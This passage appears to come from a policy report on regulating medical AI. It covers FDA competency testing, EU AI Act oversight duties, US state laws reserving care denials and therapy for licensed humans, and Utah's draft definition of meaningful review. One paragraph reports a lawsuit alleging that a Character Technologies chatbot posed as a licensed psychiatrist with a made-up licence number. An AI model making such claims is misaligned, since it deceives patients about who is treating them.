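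The comparison with doctors is useful up to a point. Exams work for doctors partly because someone who can answer hard questions about heart disease can almost certainly tell when a patient has misunderstood the instructions. It is harder to predict one of a language model's abilities from another, so a high exam score is weaker evidence about abilities the exam didn't test. The tests with rephrased questions and long conversations should help. The comparison also raises a legal problem, because the states, not the FDA, license doctors. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work.

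The paper also considers accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Companies would repeat the benchmark tests, have clinicians review samples of real outputs and watch for declining performance. Monitoring can reveal problems that no earlier study would have found, but it needs a regulator that can act quickly on bad results. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* notes that these ideas may require new legal powers.

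### How doctors, companies and patients replied

The FDA took comments until October 19 and received more than 500, according to *GenAI*, published by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The AMA, the largest association of American physicians, called for risk-based oversight, which is broadly what the grid offers. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups also want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of their products.

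The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, accepts the two axes but wants to limit how the FDA uses them. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it argues that the FDA should first apply section 520(o) to determine whether software is a device, then use the grid to decide what evidence to expect rather than to create new device classes. It asks for objective criteria and worked examples because companies and reviewers could easily disagree about when information becomes "action-directing". It also warns that sharp boundaries encourage companies to design products around the boundary instead of the risk. The two depression designs suggest that existing law already encourages this.

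The Chamber would also replace tests of general "competency" with tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information or recognizing when a patient needs urgent care. This would avoid implying that a program has a doctor's all-round ability. But users of an open-ended chatbot will still ask about tasks that nobody tested, which is the problem that led the FDA to propose competency tests. The FDA's benchmark elements are already fairly specific, so the two sides may be closer than they sound.

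They disagree more clearly about patients. The Chamber objects to treating software as riskier simply because a patient uses it. It argues that the rating should depend on how an output leads to action, including whether a qualified person reviews it first. Information that a patient takes to a later appointment is safer than advice to change a dose tonight, but the company can't make the patient wait for the appointment before acting on it.

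Innolitics, which advises device companies, strongly favours shifting the burden of evidence until after a product goes on sale. It argues that a premarket study tests one version of the product, months before launch, and can cost enough to bankrupt a small company. The shift would save companies money, but patients would use the product while its benefits and risks were less certain.

Patients also sent comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Ruttenberg (2026), a neuroscientist and autism advocate, complained in *The FDA Is Asking the Public How to Regulate AI Medical Devices* that the paper never mentions neurodivergent users. Although one advocate can't represent patients in general, the omission plausibly creates a risk. The proposed subgroup tests cover demographics, dialects, accents and literacy, but a chatbot that judges urgency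 from a person's words could also fail someone who describes severe pain in an unusually flat or literal way.

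## The European duty to build AI that people can oversee

In the United States, a company can sometimes avoid FDA review by letting doctors check its software's advice, but the EU's AI Act has no such exemption. A company whose AI medical device needs outside assessment will have to build the means of human oversight into the product or tell hospitals how to provide them, and each hospital will have to assign that oversight to competent people. These duties are already law, but they don't apply to medical devices until August 2, 2028. EU legislators are considering whether to exempt medical devices from most of the Act before then.

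### How a medical device becomes a high-risk AI system

Article 6(1) of the Act, which a law firm reprints with the latest changes in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), makes an AI system high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is a product that falls under one of the EU laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product.
2. That law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on sale or into use.

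Annex I lists the Medical Device Regulation (MDR) and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR), which covers tests on samples such as blood. The third party is a notified body, an organization that a member state has designated to assess products. Europe has no central agency that authorizes devices as the FDA does.

Because of the second condition, a device's risk class largely determines whether it is high-risk under Article 6(1). Under the MDR, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, and all devices in those classes must be assessed by a notified body. Makers of most class I devices certify their own products, so those devices are not high-risk under Article 6(1). The depression software that could avoid FDA review by showing psychiatrists its studies would almost certainly be high-risk in Europe, regardless of what it showed them.

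The MDR lets hospitals make some devices for their own patients without a notified body. The second condition therefore doesn't seem to apply to AI tools built this way, even though a bad one can hurt patients as much as a bad commercial tool.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which amended the Act in July 2026, also narrowed the term "safety component". AI that only adds convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health and safety. This could help the maker of a scanner with a minor AI feature, but not the maker of stand-alone diagnostic software, because that software is itself the product. The Commission consulted on guidelines for classifying such cases until June 23, 2026, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and still has to adopt a final version.

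### Article 14, applied to a head CT tool

Suppose a company sells a tool that checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologist's queue. A radiologist eventually reads every scan, but if the tool misses a bleed, the patient waits longer than they should.

Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the company to design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the company has met the Act's other requirements. The company has to consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a short-staffed hospital treating unflagged scans as normal and leaving them until morning.

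Paragraph 3 makes the measures depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The company can build them into the product where technically feasible, identify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists five things that the person overseeing the system must be able to do. Only the first column below comes from the law, and the second is one plausible reading of it for the CT tool.

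| What the overseer must be able to do | What that could mean for the CT tool |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | The instructions give its miss rate for small bleeds, and a monthly report shows whether flags fell after the hospital changed scanners |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training and the screen itself warn that an unflagged scan may still show a bleed |
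| Interpret the output correctly | The tool outlines the suspected bleed and explains what its confidence score means |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The radiologist can move any scan up or down the queue |
| Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control puts the queue back in order of arrival without losing a scan |

The company must enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate", in the version on the European Commission's site. Some flexibility is unavoidable because the provision covers recruitment software as well as software for brain scans. But this flexibility also means that two companies with similar tools could reach quite different conclusions about what they must provide to the radiologist.

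### What the hospital has to do

The Act calls an organization that uses an AI system its deployer. Under Article 26, a deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must follow the provider's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities. It must keep the system's automatic logs, if it controls them, for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

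For the CT tool, the hospital would need radiologists who know its weak points, and one of them should be able to switch it off at any hour without a manager's permission. The rule does not mention time, which meaningful review also requires, although a court or regulator could interpret "support" to include it. A hospital that bought the tool and then doubled each radiologist's workload would have a fair chance of complying with the rule as written.

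Article 26 also doesn't generally require the hospital to tell patients about the tool. Its duty to inform people covers systems in Annex III, a separate list of uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. A device that is high-risk only under Article 6(1) isn't on that list.

A weaker training duty already applies. Article 4 originally required organizations to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. Since July 2026, organizations have only had to take measures to help staff develop that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. Until 2028, this is nearly all the Act requires of a European hospital in training the CT tool's users.

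### No duty to approve every output

Article 14 requires that the overseer be able to reject any output of a medical device, but it doesn't require anyone to examine every output or approve each one before it takes effect. The CT tool reorders the queue before anyone has looked at the scan, and no paragraph of the article prohibits this.

Article 14 requires case-by-case review only in paragraph 5, which covers remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though police and border authorities may be exempted. The legislators could have required the same for medicine but didn't. Software that issued reports on normal chest X-rays by itself could therefore in principle satisfy Article 14, provided that people could monitor it, reverse its reports and stop it.

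Other laws can still require human review. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts some fully automated decisions, and national law reserves certain acts for doctors. The company's instructions may matter more from day to day. If they state that a radiologist must read every scan, Article 26 of the AI Act obliges the hospital to follow them. If they permit less review, the hospital is largely free to organize the work as it likes. A company could therefore strongly influence how much human review European patients get, subject to what its notified body will accept.

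### Where the research exemption ends

Two provisions exempt most research from the Act. One of them, Article 2(6), covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research, along with their output. An AI system that a university built only to propose new molecules would be exempt. A commercial chatbot that a scientist uses for the same purpose would not, because its developer made it for general use, though it wouldn't normally be a high-risk system.

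Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it goes on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions (text in Osborne Clarke, *Changes made in the AI Act proposed by European Commission*, 2026).

Suppose a university hospital develops the CT tool itself, hoping to license it to a company. Training and testing the model on old scans are exempt. Once radiologists begin working from the reordered queue in a trial, the hospital is testing in real-world conditions, which the exemption doesn't cover. If the hospital keeps using the tool after the trial, it has put the tool into service, and the exemption doesn't apply even if the hospital calls the work "research". It is unclear under the Act whether a silent trial, in which the tool runs on live scans but nobody sees its output, is exempt. Such a trial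 can't affect any patient's care, but the scans and the setting are real.

Article 60 sets conditions for real-world testing, including a testing plan, informed consent, oversight by qualified people and outputs that people can reverse or disregard. The 2026 regulation extended this article to medical devices. The device law on clinical studies still applies, so an ethics committee would normally review the trial.

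### The timetable after Regulation 2026/1744

The duties for medical devices were due to start on August 2, 2027, but the 2026 regulation postponed them by a year, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were late. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dates the European Parliament's position to June 16, 2026, the Council's decision to June 29 and the act itself to July 8. The act appeared in the Official Journal on July 24, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

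| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| July 27, 2026 | The regulation enters into force |
| August 1, 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with device law |
| August 2, 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which AI Act duties it will limit because other product law protects people equally well |
| January 28, 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under device law to apply for designation under the AI Act |
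| August 2, 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 start to apply to AI medical devices |
| August 2, 2030 | Systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they were on the market earlier |

Most of the standards are still unfinished. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, the company and its notified body have to work out for themselves what "effectively oversee" means for a CT tool.

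Older products are largely exempt from the new requirements. A company that sells the first unit of its CT tool in July 2028, for example, can keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. The hospital's duties under Article 26 don't apply to such a tool either. The exception is the 2030 deadline for public authorities, though it isn't clear how many public hospitals count as such. This gives companies a reason to launch early and then avoid significant design changes, even though such software often needs updating to stay accurate.

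### Should device law be enough?

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A, which include the MDR and IVDR. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products covered by Section B, such as cars and aircraft. Legislators are supposed to write matching requirements into the law for each of those products instead. The dispute is about whether to move medical devices from Section A to Section B.

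Medical Device Network (2026) reported that Parliament backed the move by a large majority on March 26, 2026. The Council wanted the two sets of rules to apply in parallel. MedTech Europe, the device industry's association, acknowledges that the Council prevailed. The final regulation moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

The industry complains that it faces duplicate requirements. In *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, MedTech Europe gives the example of pathology software for detecting cancer. Its maker must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale under the MDR, and the association argues that a separate assessment of the AI would add no meaningful safety check. In *EU AI Act exemptions for medical devices*, lawyers at Hogan Lovells likewise expect dual compliance to delay products.

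*Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a paper by the campaign group Health Action International, which opposes the move, replies that devices would keep the "high-risk" label but lose any meaningful high-risk obligations. It doubts that copying the Act's requirements into device law would close the gap. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organizations, warned in September against removing devices from the AI Act under cover of the device-law reform, according to *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026). Some of its members are notified bodies that earn fees from these assessments, so they have a financial interest in the outcome, as the manufacturers do.

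Under Article 43(3), the AI requirements form part of the assessment that device law already requires, and companies can combine much of the paperwork, so the complaint about a separate assessment seems overstated. The shortage of assessors is a better objection. The European Commission has said that notified bodies' limited capacity was one reason critical devices risked disappearing from the European market under the MDR. These bodies will now have to learn to assess AI as well.

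The choice probably matters less for manufacturers' human oversight duties than for those of hospitals. Device law already requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of errors in use, and an equivalent of Article 14 would be fairly easy to add. But device law mostly regulates manufacturers. When legislators moved machinery to Section B, they told the Commission to carry over the design requirements, including human oversight, and several duties of providers, but not Article 26. If medical devices followed the same route, EU law might not specifically require anyone to put a competent, properly supported person in charge of the CT tool.

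The 2026 regulation contains a more limited remedy for duplication. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit particular AI Act duties because product law gives equal or better protection. It can limit Article 14 this way but not Article 26, and Parliament or the Council can block its decision. This approach seems better because the Commission would have to show, for each duty, that device law is equivalent.

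Legislators may not wait for it. On December 16, 2025, the Commission published COM(2025) 1023, a proposal to simplify device law that would also make the device rules the primary framework for AI devices (Taylor Wessing, 2026). Parliament's public health committee has approved a version that keeps most of the original proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December 2026. On December 8 the Council reached a political agreement on its own compromise text (Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026)). Nothing changes until Parliament and the Council adopt the same text, so devices stay in Section A for now.

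### Testing whether oversight is effective

An inspector can easily check whether the CT tool has a stop control and whether the radiologists attended training, but it is much harder to check whether their oversight is "effective", the word Article 14 uses. What an authority would have to prove matters because a large company can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a breach.

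In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier point out that the Act requires companies to enable awareness of automation bias but doesn't regulate the bias itself. A warning on the screen might satisfy that duty even if it didn't change anyone's behaviour. They also argue that the Act puts too much of the responsibility on providers, because the causes of the bias include working conditions that only the deployer controls. They suggest that the technical standards should draw on current research into how people use AI.

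Nobody can define "reasonable care" in advance for every operation, yet courts regularly apply it to surgeons because they can compare one surgeon with others and draw on decades of cases. There is hardly any such practice yet for the oversight of AI, so the delay in the standards is more damaging than it would be elsewhere.

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024), Markus Langer, Kevin Baum and Nadine Schlicker treat oversight as a detection task, in which a person has to distinguish wrong outputs from right ones. Measuring this requires at least two numbers: how many of the wrong outputs the person rejects, and how many of the right outputs the person rejects.

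Suppose the CT tool is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans. A radiologist who corrects 40 of those errors but also overrules 19 correct answers leaves 29 mistakes. A second radiologist corrects the same 40 but overrules 95 correct answers, leaving 105 mistakes, more than twice as many as the tool would have made alone. Yet the second radiologist would look more vigilant in the hospital's logs because they intervene far more often. This count treats all mistakes as equal, but a real test would have to weight them, since a missed bleed is much worse than a false alarm. A low override rate is just as ambiguous, because the tool may be excellent or the radiologist may have stopped checking the scans.

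Getting both numbers requires someone who knows the right answers, and the obvious method is to plant errors. Airports already use software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could do something similar in a training session, using old scans with known diagnoses and deliberately wrong flags. Doing this in live work would be riskier because a fake emergency at the top of the queue delays a real one.

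Ben Green proposed more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that before a public agency adopts an algorithm, it should have to produce evidence that the people overseeing the algorithm can do what the policy expects of them. Applied to Article 14, this requirement would prevent a company from relying on a radiologist to catch the tool's errors unless it had shown that radiologists do catch them.

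Device makers could do this by adding wrong outputs to the usability tests they already run, in which typical users try out a product. This would cost far less than a clinical trial. However, the results would probably make the product look better than it would in practice. Volunteers concentrate more when they know they are being tested. The test would also need more errors than a good tool normally makes, and people tend to miss things they rarely see. A hospital could correct for some of this by repeating the test with its own staff on an ordinary night shift, but Article 26 does not specifically require this.

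## Decisions the law reserves for a licensed clinician

The EU's AI Act lets a hospital use an AI medical device without anyone approving each output. Some American states are stricter about a few decisions. In Washington State, an insurer can let software approve a hip replacement, but only a licensed professional can refuse one as medically unnecessary. In Illinois, a company can't offer therapy from a chatbot, even if the chatbot performs well.

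### Why a licence belongs to a person

Every US state defines the practice of medicine by law and forbids it to anyone without a licence. The definitions are broad. California's covers anyone who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for a physical or mental condition, and doing so without a licence is a crime even if the diagnosis is right and the patient recovers. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of law in *Dent v. West Virginia* (1889), reasoning that few patients can judge a doctor's skill and so must rely on the licence.

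To get a medical licence, a doctor needs a medical degree, passes in national exams and at least a year of supervised training. A state board can then investigate complaints, fine the doctor, order retraining, or suspend or revoke the licence, according to *U.S. Health Care Has a Decision-Making Problem. Can AI Help?* from Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania. The risk of losing their licence, and with it their livelihood, gives doctors a reason to be careful that exams can't provide.

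Software fits the licensing system badly. Examiners test a doctor on a small part of medicine and assume that the doctor will be much the same next year, whereas a vendor can replace a model overnight. But a licence holder doesn't have to be human, since hospitals and pharmacies hold licences too. Many states deliberately stop ordinary companies from practising medicine, so that managers can't overrule a doctor to save money. Apart from those bans, legislators mostly had no alternative to human clinicians to consider. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Work* page describes the state's medical rules as resting "on the assumption that a licensed human does the work", and adds that most of them still fit.

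Pennsylvania is testing in court whether an AI company can violate medical licensing law. In May 2026 it sued Character Technologies after one of the company's chatbots allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a made-up licence number. According to the law firm Manatt Health's *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), the state accuses the company itself of practising medicine without a licence, so the state doesn't have to show that anyone was hurt. By mid-2026 no court had ruled that the company broke the law.

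### The disputes over nH Predict and Cigna

In prior authorization, an insurer decides before treatment whether it will pay. A refusal doesn't forbid the treatment, but few patients can afford surgery or a month in a nursing home without coverage. Two disputes made insurers' use of software in these refusals a political issue.

The first case concerns nH Predict, a UnitedHealth subsidiary's tool for estimating how long a patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in Minnesota. They allege that the company used the estimates to override patients' own doctors and pressed its staff to keep close to the estimates, and that over 90% of the denials that patients appealed were reversed. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps to plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

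In February 2025 a federal judge let the contract claims continue and dismissed most of the others, without deciding whether the allegations are true. The 90% figure doesn't measure the tool's error rate, because the families estimate that about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients probably had unusually strong cases. In 2024, investigators for a US Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, but they didn't show that the algorithm caused the increase.

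The Cigna dispute involves simpler software. In March 2023 the news organization ProPublica, working from internal documents, reported that a Cigna system checked each claim against a list of tests and treatments the company would cover for the patient's diagnosis. Claims that didn't match went to company doctors in batches. Over two months in 2022 the doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said that the system used no AI, sped up payment for routine tests and was used only after patients had received care. Patients sued, and in 2025 a federal judge in California let part of the case go ahead.

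Doctors signed Cigna's denials, so a law that only required a doctor to make the decision would have changed little. California already had such a law. According to the *State AI Health Tracker*, Arkansas has had one since 2017, and it rules out denial by AI alone although it never mentions AI.

### What the denial laws require

California's legislature passed SB 1120 in 2024. Its sponsor, Senator Josh Becker, called it the Physicians Make Decisions Act, although other licensed professionals may make the decisions too. Becker warned that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's history (Mountain View Voice). Washington and Iowa followed in 2026. Federal rules cover Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of the government's own insurance.

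| Rules | Who must decide or review a denial | What AI may do |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 42 CFR 422.566 | A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise | Assist, if the decision reflects the individual patient's circumstances |
| California SB 1120 | A licensed physician or professional competent in the clinical issues | Assist, but not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity |
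| Washington SB 5395 | A licensed physician or professional acting within their scope of practice | Approve requests, but not be the sole means of denying, delaying or modifying care |
| Iowa HF 2635 | A physician in the same or a similar specialty, if a physician made the request | Review requests first, but not be the sole basis for a denial, delay or downgrade |

All three state laws also make the reviewer easier to identify. Under the California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), a denial sent to a doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) requires disclosure of the reviewer's credentials and specialty. The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2635* (2026), which applies to requests made from January 2027, goes furthest. The reviewer must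 sign a statement of the specific reasons, and the treating doctor can demand a conversation with a qualified reviewer within seven business days. Someone other than the original reviewer must handle any appeal. The state can suspend a review company's authority to do reviews if it repeatedly breaks the rules.

The Washington law lets software approve care without a human but never deny it. This makes sense because a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, which gives it every reason to look for the mistake, while a wrong denial leaves the patient without care and saves the insurer money, at least at first. According to *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?* (2025), by the law firm Cooley, most of the state laws allow quick approvals, though bills in Minnesota and Connecticut would have banned AI from the process altogether.

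A ban on using software as the "sole basis" for a denial is weak by itself. If software recommends a denial and a doctor reads its one-paragraph summary before agreeing, the insurer can say the software wasn't the only basis. Washington partly addresses this by requiring the reviewer to consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history. Iowa requires a written attestation of the reviewer's qualifications, but not of how long they spent on the case.

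State laws also leave many patients unprotected. Federal law largely exempts Medicare Advantage from state insurance rules, and also exempts health plans that employers fund themselves, which cover most Americans insured through work. The patients in the nH Predict case had Medicare Advantage, so California's law wouldn't have protected them. They depend on a federal regulation that requires a health professional to review an expected denial before the insurer issues it (FindLaw, *Organization determinations*). In February 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, clarified that an algorithm relying on a larger dataset instead of the patient's own history and doctor's advice "would not be compliant" (quoted in AAMC, *CMS Addresses Use of AI in Medicare Advantage Plans*). The Biden administration also proposed a rule to stop these plans from discriminating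 when they use AI, but the Trump administration left it out of the final regulation in April 2025 (Patil and Graham, 2025, *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*).

CMS has since brought AI into the government's own Medicare plan. Since January 2026, its WISeR programme has used technology companies to review requests for certain treatments in six states. CMS says licensed clinicians make the denials, but it pays the companies a share of the money saved. Clinicians at these companies may feel pressure to agree with the software even when they have the time and training to disagree.

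### Therapy in Illinois

In August 2025, Illinois reserved psychotherapy for human therapists through the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy in the state unless a licensed professional conducts it. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Religious counselling, peer support and self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy are exempt.

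Licensed therapists can still use AI for some work, under rules that vary by task:

| Task | Rule for the therapist |
|---|---|
| Scheduling, billing and similar administration | AI may do it |
| Recording or transcribing a session for AI to help with notes | Only with the client's written consent |
| Drafting a treatment plan | Only if the therapist reviews and approves it |
| Therapeutic communication with the client | AI may not do it |
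| Detecting the client's emotions or mental state | AI may not do it |

The law requires case-by-case review of treatment plans. It doesn't allow review as a safeguard for conversation, perhaps because a therapist can't realistically approve each reply before a distressed client sees it. If the therapist read the transcript the next morning, the client might already have acted on bad advice.

Other states have copied much of this. Colorado and Maine adopted similar limits in 2026, according to Manatt Health. Vermont is more permissive and lets mental health professionals prescribe or recommend therapeutic software that counts as a medical device. In Arizona, the licensing board rather than the legislature made the rules, which from January 2027 will require behavioural health professionals to get informed consent before they use AI in their services (Holland & Knight, 2026).

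The Illinois law is easier to apply to a company that sells "AI therapy" than to one that offers a general chatbot and never calls it therapy. Someone who talks to the general chatbot about their depression every night gets much the same kind of conversation, possibly from a system that nobody tested for that purpose. So the law discourages companies from calling a product therapy and submitting it to clinical tests. Some of these products may well help. In a 2025 trial of 210 adults, people with depression who used Therabot, a chatbot from Dartmouth College, reported an average 51% fall in symptoms. The trial compared them with people on a waiting list, who also improved somewhat, and staff monitored the chatbot's messages. This is decent evidence that a supervised chatbot is better than waiting, which is the alternative for many patients, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is as good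 as a therapist.

### State laws in 2026 and the federal attempts to override them

According to Manatt Health, by about July 2026 state legislators had introduced more than 280 bills on AI in health that year, and 33 had become law in 22 states.

| Subject | Bills introduced | Laws enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 88 | 12 |
| AI in clinical care | 46 | 7 |
| Insurers' use of AI | 45 | 6 |
| Liability for harm | About 20 | 0 |

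Manatt's discussion of the insurer figure describes new limits on AI denials in Alabama, Colorado, Georgia and Minnesota but leaves out the Washington and Iowa laws, so the figure may be low.

The White House has tried to discourage state AI laws in general. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge those it considered too burdensome, and the Commerce Department to evaluate them by March 2026. The Commerce Department hadn't published its evaluation by July. An executive order can't cancel a state statute. That takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In April the Justice Department backed a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's broad law on AI discrimination, and a court halted enforcement. Colorado then replaced the law with a much narrower one that exempts most health care providers. Political pressure can also work without a lawsuit. KSL's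 *Utah built a shield against AI harm* describes how a Utah AI bill failed in 2026 after the White House objected.

Congress has been less willing to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing them. A bipartisan draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on developing AI models, but it explicitly exempts laws on how people use the models. The insurance and therapy laws concern use, so they would probably stay in force. As of July 2026, nobody had formally introduced the draft.

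### What counts as meaningful review

Most of these laws require human review without defining it. On November 24, 2026, Utah's AI policy office and a state representative, Dave Shallenberger, published a draft definition as part of a bill they hope to introduce in 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), an article on a site about AI in health care, describes the draft's three classes of clinical AI.

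| Class | What the system does | Where it could operate |
|---|---|---|
| Assistive | Drafts notes or suggests a diagnosis, and takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides to | Any health facility that keeps the required records |
| Directive | Takes a clinical action before a provider reviews it, under an approved written protocol | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |
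| Integrated autonomous | Diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review | Only under a temporary agreement with the state |

The agreement is a regulatory sandbox, a time-limited contract that relaxes some rules for a supervised trial, and Utah already has one for a company that renews prescriptions with AI. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed provider with the power to change or reject an output judges it for the particular patient before that patient receives it. Five practices don't count:

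1. Checking only a sample of outputs.
2. Checking an output after it has reached the patient.
3. Confirming only that the system ran or that a form is complete.
4. Letting an output go ahead unless the clinician stops it.
5. Review by a clinician who has too many outputs, or too little time or information, to judge the one in front of them.

The draft covers clinical AI rather than insurers, but Cigna's system is a good test of the fifth rule. ProPublica reported that one of the company's doctors rejected about 121,000 claims in two months. A doctor who did nothing else for 40 hours a week would have to reject more than 300 an hour, or one about every ten seconds. Nobody can read a medical record that fast, so this fails the rule. The draft gives less guidance on a doctor who approves 40 routine blood pressure prescriptions an hour. If the screen shows the last few readings, the kidney tests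 and the other drugs, 90 seconds may be plenty for a stable patient, but it is far too little for one with a complicated history. A fixed limit on cases per hour would be easier to enforce but wrong for many cases. An inspector would do better to look at the time spent on each case and test whether the doctor notices planted errors.

Auditing a sample doesn't satisfy the first rule, however good the auditors are. Suppose software renews 10,000 prescriptions and gets 1% of them wrong. A doctor who carefully checks a random 500 should find about five of the 100 mistakes. That gives the company a rough estimate of how often the system fails, but leaves about 95 patients with the wrong prescription. Sampling is useful supervision, but the draft rightly doesn't let a company present it as a check on each patient's care.

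The veto is harder to judge. Software might adjust insulin doses overnight, message the doctor and apply each new dose at 8 a.m. unless the doctor objects. A doctor who doesn't respond may have agreed or may have been asleep. Requiring a click to approve each dose doesn't guarantee any thought either, but a missed click leaves the patient on a dose that a doctor chose. That is usually safer, though not when the old dose is the problem. The draft would treat the insulin software as directive rather than ban it, so the company would need an approved protocol and an agreement with the state.

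The definition of "clinical action" will matter to hospitals. It could make the European CT tool, which moves suspicious scans up the queue before a radiologist has seen them, either assistive or directive. A hospital could use an assistive tool freely but would need the state's agreement to use a directive one.

The draft also says hospitals can't make using an AI tool a condition of employment. This should help clinicians who distrust a tool, but it wouldn't protect those who use the tool and get into trouble for overruling it too often. The state says the text is "not set in stone", and adding that protection would strengthen the definition.

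### Do these laws protect patients or professional incomes?

Economists have long suspected that licensing protects the people who hold the licences. Milton Friedman argued in 1962 that American doctors used it to limit competition and keep their incomes high. Some evidence supports this. In 2016 Morris Kleiner and colleagues found that routine check-ups for children cost 3% to 16% less in states that gave nurse practitioners more independence from doctors, with no detectable effect on infant mortality. Licensing boards often consist mainly of people who practise the profession. North Carolina's dental board, for example, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth, and in 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the board wasn't immune from antitrust law.

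Professional groups have pushed for some of the AI laws. Washington's medical association developed SB 5395 with the state's hospital association and a company of surgeons (WSMA, 2026). The Iowa Medical Society (2026) called HF 2635 a top legislative priority. Advocates of autonomous AI want to open the market instead. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill from a think tank, would let states license AI as a provider of care. It argues that medicine never advanced by "freezing practice until certainty exists".

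Supporters of the laws can point out that a rule may work whatever the motive behind it. They also have allies with no fees to protect, such as the consumer group Public Citizen, whose *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) supported the state medical licensing board's call to suspend Utah's prescription pilot. Not all the supporters' arguments are good, though. *Orwall bill to improve prior authorization transparency signed into law* (2026), from the Washington Senate Democrats, quotes Senator Tina Orwall, who sponsored Washington's law, as saying that only physicians should deny care because "they've taken an oath to do no harm". But her law also lets other licensed professionals deny care, and the doctors who signed Cigna's denials had presumably taken such an oath.

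The objection seems weak against the insurance laws. If those laws existed to create work for doctors, they would also require a doctor to review approvals, which far outnumber refusals. Treating doctors and hospitals do earn more when insurers refuse less often, but here their interests mostly match their patients'. People who pay premiums might lose if insurers end up covering more unnecessary treatment.

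This objection is much stronger against the therapy laws, which ban a cheaper competitor outright instead of requiring someone to check it. A legislature that cared only about patients would probably allow a chatbot that had done well in trials, with a professional responsible for monitoring it. Vermont's exception for prescribed software comes close, but patients must still go through a professional first. Illinois has no comparable exception for software that talks to clients.

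## When AI may act without a clinician reviewing each case

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It was the first device the agency allowed to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. The FDA has since authorized a few more such products. Illinois banned therapy by chatbot in 2025, but Utah is running a trial that could end with software renewing prescriptions by itself.

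### An eye test with two answers

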